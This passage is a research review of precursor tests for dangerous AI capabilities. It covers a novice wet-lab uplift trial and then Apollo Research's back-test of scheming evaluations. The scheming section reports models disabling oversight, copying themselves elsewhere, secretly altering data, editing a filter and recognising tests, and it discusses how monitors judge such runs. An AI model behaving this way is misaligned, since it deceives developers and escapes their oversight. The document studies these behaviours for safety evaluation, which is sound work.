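Of the three groups of forecasters, the virologists were furthest from the result, although they presumably knew the work best. Their biggest error was expecting almost a third of beginners to succeed without any AI. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be chance. Still, asking experts what people find difficult may be an unreliable way to choose precursor tasks.

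The errors went in both directions. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, many more than Hong and colleagues had expected. This was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it involves sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But assembling DNA and producing virus were much harder than the pilot tests had suggested.

After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI benchmark scores have tended to outpace such forecasts.

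### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A common explanation for the trial's result is that the novices lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people get from doing laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. On this view, the novices couldn't use the models' knowledge without that skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI and found a different problem. They looked at DNA assembly, where participants first had to choose the right materials and method, a task they could do entirely on a computer.

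The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Of these, 12 (21%) succeeded, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 29 people whose final attempt used both the right materials and the right method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical part was 41%.

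They acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the practical work. But for at least 31 of the 60 people who requested materials, the final attempt could not have worked however well they carried it out. The models had often given them incorrect advice.

This is odd, because two of the models available in the trial later did well on ABC-Bench's DNA design task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% and Claude Opus 4 scored 71%, compared with 33% for the experts. The tasks weren't the same, but both required working out which pieces of DNA would fit together. Elicitation is a likely reason for the difference. On ABC-Bench, the models had software for analysing sequences and a carefully written prompt, while in the trial they depended on what a novice thought to tell them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models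 do.

A high score on computer work may therefore mislead testers about how much the same model can help a novice. Testers who want a precursor for novice uplift could give the model the kind of incomplete questions that novices ask.

### Whether the trial understates the risk

The trial may underestimate how much AI can help with laboratory work, because it used mid-2025 models and people who had little practice with them. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failing experiment. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered people, and they think a new trial could find greater uplift.

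Inexperience with AI probably isn't the whole explanation, though. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading an accurate description.

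The trial was also easier than a real attempt would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory, the equipment and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They simplified the DNA assembly and let people work on the tasks separately, so nobody had to connect them into one continuous process. These choices would tend to make success more common in both groups. The trial doesn't show whether AI would help more or less with the parts it left out.

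Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Many beginners learned to grow cells within weeks, which supports their argument. More reassuringly, over 90% of people failed to complete the full set of core tasks, with or without AI.

The trial was also too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower, which left few successes to compare. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would have required at least 250 people in each group.

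### Whether the four tests form a ladder

Models reached expert level on written tests before anyone found that they clearly helped with laboratory work. This looks much like the gap between security knowledge and practical attacks, and it fits the assumption that models acquire easier sub-skills first. But the evidence for an order is weaker than in hacking, where testers can give the same model a quiz and a simulated network to attack, then compare the results.

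The trial's results depend on the participants' ability as well as the model's. Five participants completed the core tasks without AI, so a novice doesn't need a model's knowledge to succeed. A weak participant could fail even with an excellent model. The target capability therefore has to be a difference in success between groups of people. That difference is harder to measure than a model's score, and it can change as people get better at using AI, even if the model stays the same.

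The trial also couldn't have revealed an inversion. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, so the result is for a whole generation of models rather than any single one. To look for inversions, researchers would need to give different groups different models, including some that do badly on the written tests, and see whether any of those helped. METR notes that adding a model costs little once the participants are there, but each extra group would need enough people to give a clear answer.

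The order of the tasks within the trial isn't useful evidence either, because the researchers fixed part of it in advance. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce virus. The RNA task opened only at the 23rd session, which may be one reason so few people completed it.

The dates do show that the written tests gave some warning. A model had passed the Virology Capabilities Test's expert level by April 2025. By late August, at least four months later, AI still had no large measurable effect on novices' completion of the core tasks. The full length of the warning is unknown and hard to measure, because trials with novices are slow and expensive. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A developer who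 waited for a trial to show that novices could succeed would learn of the danger long after releasing the model.

METR therefore recommends running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. It also notes that this trial covers only novices. AI might help a team of trained biologists much sooner, or in different ways, and a test for this would be harder to design.

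### Tests closer to practical work

Leading models now beat experts on most of the written tests, which, like the security quizzes, have become too easy to be informative. Some newer benchmarks measure skills that lie between knowing the facts and doing the laboratory work.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions drawn from the records of real biology laboratories. The agents were given the evidence available at the time and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge, so knowing the facts and thinking to use them are evidently separate skills even in recent models.

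The scores call for some caution because each agent tried each task only once. The criteria were also based on the laboratory's own decisions, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. The researchers reworked tasks that a model had solved too easily, which makes the final set harder than typical laboratory decisions.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments, including unclear images and results from failed experiments. Earlier benchmarks often use figures that scientists selected for publication, which are much easier to read than what a beginner sees at the bench.

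Such tests could give a later and more useful warning than WMDP. Novices in the trial needed help when their experiments went wrong, and a model that can read a poor photograph and suggest the right next step should be better at helping them. But someone following a good published method may have to make few such decisions, and a robot could take over some of the handling. To find out whether uplift requires these skills, researchers would have to measure them in the same models they give to novices.

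## A back-test of precursor tests for scheming

For one danger, scheming, Apollo Research has measured both the precursor skills and the target capability in the same set of models. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024 Apollo designed tests of two simpler skills that it expected models to need for scheming, and that December it published direct tests of scheming. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is a *back-test*, a check of a forecasting method against known outcomes. Apollo found that the precursor tests would not have given reliable warning, though it describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a full paper.

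### Reasoning about oneself and about others

To deceive an overseer, a model has to realise that someone is watching it and could change or replace it, and work out what that person knows. Apollo therefore tested *self-reasoning*, in which a model must take account of itself to solve a problem, and *theory of mind*, the ability to track what others know or believe. It regarded both as necessary components of scheming, much like the "but for" skills that Pistillo and Stix describe.

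Apollo wanted to know whether models could use these skills when acting as agents, as well as answer questions about them. A model that can do one can't always do the other. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may understand people's beliefs in a story but fail to understand the beliefs of someone it is interacting with directly.

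An early trial of the tests used OpenAI's models. Apollo rated a skill as strong if a model passed at least half of the tasks in their hard versions, moderate if it did so only in the medium versions, and weak if only in the easy ones. The ratings below come from OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* (August 2024) and *o1 system card* (September 2024). The scheming rates come from the December 2024 edition of the *o1 system card*.

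| | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about itself (questions) | Moderate | Strong |
| Other people's beliefs (questions) | Strong | Strong |
| Self-reasoning (agent tasks) | Weak | Moderate |
| Theory of mind (agent tasks) | Weak | Moderate |
| **Tried to disable oversight** | 0% | 4% |
| **Tried to copy itself elsewhere** | 0% | 2% |
| **Secretly altered data** | 0% | 26% |

Apollo judged from the August ratings that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, and its later scheming rates of zero are consistent with that. But the precursor ratings and the scheming rates rose in the same model. By September, Apollo had concluded that o1-preview had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. Testers would have had advance warning only if they had acted on GPT-4o's weak rating instead of waiting for a moderate one.

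Apollo also changed its definition of scheming in those months. In August it described scheming as gaming oversight to achieve a goal, and in December as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The definitions overlap heavily, but tests designed for the first might be worse at predicting results under the second.

### Twenty-two models and three levels of hints

For the back-test, Apollo ran 22 models as simple agents on every precursor task and every scheming task, 100 times each, and recorded how often they succeeded. In one self-reasoning task, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambles that word in everything the model writes, so it has to notice this and change the filter. In one theory-of-mind task, the model uses a doctor's email to organise a gender-reveal party without letting the parent find out the baby's sex early. In the scheming tasks, the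 model has a goal and discovers that its developers or users want something else. It succeeds if it deceives or subverts them to pursue its own goal.

Apollo wrote easy, medium and hard versions of each task by changing how much help the prompt gave.

| Version | Help in the filter task | Help in a scheming task |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The filter's existence and the location of its word list | An order to pursue the goal at all costs, a reminder to compare it with the developers' goals, and a suggested way to protect it |
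| Medium | Advice to try the word and look for clues | The same order and reminder |
| Hard | None | The order alone |

The levels have the same names in both sets, but they aren't equally hard. Even the hard scheming prompt pushes the model firmly towards its goal, whereas the hard version of the filter task gives the model no reason to suspect a filter.

### What the scores predicted

Apollo first checked that the hints worked. On the precursor tasks, models scored higher on the easy version than on the medium version, as expected, in 75.9% of comparisons and lower in 8.3%. For the scheming tasks, the figures were 55.3% and 7.9%. The rest were ties. Ties were much more common between the medium and hard versions because many models scored zero on both. When most models score zero on a test, their scores don't show how close each one is to having the skill.

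With 100 runs per task, luck is a poor explanation for any large difference between a model's precursor and scheming scores.

General ability correlated more strongly with the precursor scores (.816) than with the scheming scores (.412), and the second correlation was not statistically significant. If all 22 models had a general-ability score, the scheming correlation just missed the usual significance cut-off of about .42. The plausible ranges are wide, roughly .60 to .92 for the precursors and 0 to .71 for scheming, so the true difference could be modest.

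Apollo then looked for thresholds that would have worked as an alarm. Here are four invented models.

| | Precursor score | Scheming score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | .10 | .02 |
| Model B | .25 | .40 |
| Model C | .60 | .05 |
| Model D | .70 | .50 |

Suppose the alarm goes off when a model scores at least .30 on the precursors, and testers consider a scheming score above .10 dangerous. The alarm correctly goes off for D and stays silent for A, but it gives a false alarm for C and misses B. Testers could catch B by lowering the precursor threshold to .05, but then the alarm would go off for every model. They could also raise the danger threshold to .45 so that B no longer counts as a miss, but that would mean accepting a model that schemes 40% of the time.

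Apollo tried 10 precursor thresholds with 10 scheming thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models or none, but often only because the rule was almost trivially true. With thresholds of .32 for the precursors and .85 for scheming, for example, few models scheme often enough to be missed. Testers would prefer a precursor threshold at least as high as the scheming threshold, because such a test would not flag weak models but would still catch modest amounts of scheming. Many of these pairs missed at least one model, and a miss looks like an inversion when the two thresholds are equal.

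Apollo considers the miss rates unacceptable for high-risk uses. A real tester would also have done worse than the best pair in the search. With 100 pairs at each level and only 22 models, some pairs will look good by luck, and in May 2024 nobody had the scheming scores needed to pick the best one.

Apollo also tested whether models scored higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests, as it would expect if models acquire the precursors first. The models mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. However, like the security quiz and the hacking challenges, the two sets of tests have no common scale, so Apollo could reverse the result by making the precursor tasks harder or easier. It also tested finished models, so it never observed a model acquiring either ability.

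The last analysis used a straight line to predict each model's scheming score from its precursor score. The fit was poor overall, though better between the easy versions of the tests than between the medium or hard ones. We would expect a poor fit if the two sets of tests had nothing in common except general ability, which has a correlation of .816 with precursor scores and .412 with scheming scores. The correlation between precursor and scheming scores would then be about .816 × .412, or .34, and precursor scores would account for only 11% of the variation in scheming. A general benchmark would predict scheming slightly better, accounting for 17%.

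Apollo concludes that the easy precursor tests were somewhat useful and that the hard ones were "neutral or actively misleading".

### Why the alarm failed

One possibility is that models can scheme without the skills Apollo tested. Deceiving overseers presumably requires some grasp of what they know, but the scheming tasks may require very little. The model finds a document that spells out the conflict between its goal and its developers' goal, and in the easy and medium versions the prompt tells it to look for such a conflict. A model could follow those cues even if it could not discover, unprompted, that something is altering its own words.

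Apollo puts more weight on the design of the hard precursor tests, which often require one unexpected insight. In the filter task, the model has to suspect that its output is being changed after it writes it. Such changes almost never happen in ordinary use, so even very capable models didn't check for them and scored zero. These models may well have been able to reason about themselves if something had prompted them to.

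The scheming tests may have measured willingness as well as ability. Apollo Research had hoped that strongly ordering a model to pursue its goal would override any reluctance, so that the results would depend only on whether the model could see that scheming would work. It no longer believed this when it published *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* in June 2025. Any scheming shows that a model can do it, but a model that schemes 70% of the time isn't necessarily better at it than one that schemes 30% of the time.

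Other results support that view. Apollo compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released one, which presumably had similar abilities. The released version schemed about half as often when the prompt gave only a plain goal or none, but the overall rates did not differ significantly when the prompt included the strong order. Every scheming prompt in the back-test included such an order, so differences in willingness may have mattered less there than Apollo's general warning suggests.

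In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found large differences between models even with explicit encouragement. They placed five models in 400 simulated workplaces. Given a long-term goal and a light hint about how to pursue it, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B schemed in 99% of runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 63%. Detailed hints raised Claude's rate only to 69%. Claude is much more capable than Qwen3-8B, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain its lower rate.

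The exact rates are doubtful because an AI monitor decided which runs counted as scheming. On the runs that people had also labelled, the monitor's accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and it missed no scheming. All three results are possible only if it flagged every run, so the check doesn't show that it can recognise an honest one. The gap between the two models is less doubtful, since the same monitor judged both.

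Unwillingness to scheme can explain only some of the alarm's failures. Model C in the invented table, which has high precursor scores but schemes little, might be able to scheme and decline to. But unwillingness can't explain model B, which schemes often despite low precursor scores. Models like B suggest that a supposed component of scheming is unnecessary or that a precursor test is faulty. Unwillingness may also hide more misses, because some models that fail the precursor tests may be able to scheme but unwilling to show it.

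Apollo's results can't fully separate those two explanations. They do show that the hard precursor tests were badly matched to the scheming tests, since models often scored zero on the hard versions and the easy versions predicted scheming better. This mismatch explains why the hard tests failed, so their failure doesn't require giving up the ordering assumption. To test that assumption, researchers could take each model that schemes but fails a hard precursor test and check whether it passes the easy version. If it passes, it probably had the skill but missed the insight. If it fails even with the obstacle pointed out, the skill seems unnecessary, at least for schemes that simple.

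### Testing for scheming directly

Apollo advises testers to build a direct test of the dangerous capability before they consider a precursor test, and to use the direct test wherever possible, so that they don't have to guess which skills the capability requires. It also recommends more research on predicting test results in advance.

A direct test can't warn of a capability that no model has yet. GPT-4o's scores of zero on all three scheming tests in the table of OpenAI models were accurate, but they don't show whether the next model will also score zero or will secretly alter data a quarter of the time.

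Hints can partly get around this problem. A model's success at scheming with a lot of help could serve as the precursor to scheming with less, so that both tests use the same task. In Apollo's data, models seldom did better on the medium version of a scheming task than on the easy one. Ruan and colleagues found that o1 schemed in 71% of runs with a light hint and 98% with detailed guidance. But hints may also make a model more willing to scheme, so a model that would never scheme without help could still score high with it.

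Even a direct test is only a proxy for scheming in real use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) warns that prompted tests may show only that models can scheme when someone prompts them to. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, thinks the word "scheming" should apply only to a model acting of its own accord. Apollo itself has stopped trying to separate ability from inclination in this area, and expects to focus more on inclination as models improve.

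Models are also getting better at noticing artificial settings. Apollo found that models checked the sizes of files that supposedly held another model's weights, or noticed that the date was wrong, so it had to rewrite scenarios to keep them believable. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a Gemini model that recognises a test usually behaves more safily, though recognising the test sometimes leads it to misbehave. A low scheming score from a model that recognises the test is therefore weak evidence of how it would act outside the test.

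### Checks on other precursor tests

Few testers seem to have published a comparable back-test of another set of precursors. The closest is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, which tracked a harmless skill in small models. Unlike Apollo's, its method included 33 training runs in which the researcher had deliberately made the skill impossible to learn. Its combination of internal and behavioural signals gave no false alarms in these runs. For scheming, by contrast, nobody can be sure that a model with a low score lacks the ability.

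In 2025, Google DeepMind used its own tests of skills related to scheming to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It argued that this would require both basic awareness of its situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled people, and that the model had shown neither. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined that argument over three months in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model couldn't do the particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

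They also dispute that severe harm requires top-level stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. This is a good objection to using stealth as a precursor of severe harm, but the crash was an accident, so it doesn't show that a model could scheme without stealth. Their work reviews an argument and has no later scheming results to compare with the precursor scores, so it can't show whether the precursors came first.

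Google still uses the approach. The April 2026 version of its safety framework includes a level for stealth and situational awareness, and early-warning tests to judge how close a model is to reaching it. A model that reaches the level may still be acceptable to deploy if Google judges it very unlikely to have harmful inclinations, so the framework at least treats willingness as separate from ability.

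*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes how researchers could more systematically check stand-in tests for how much AI helps people do harm. They would measure the help on many pairs of stand-in and target tasks, score how similar the tasks in each pair are, and estimate how similar they must be for the stand-in to predict the target. The paper recommends a minimum correlation of .25, following standards in behavioural science. That is far too low for a test used as an alarm, because it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the target. A developer deciding whether to release a model would also need the figures from Apollo's threshold search, which are how many dangerous models the test would miss and how many harmless ones it would flag.
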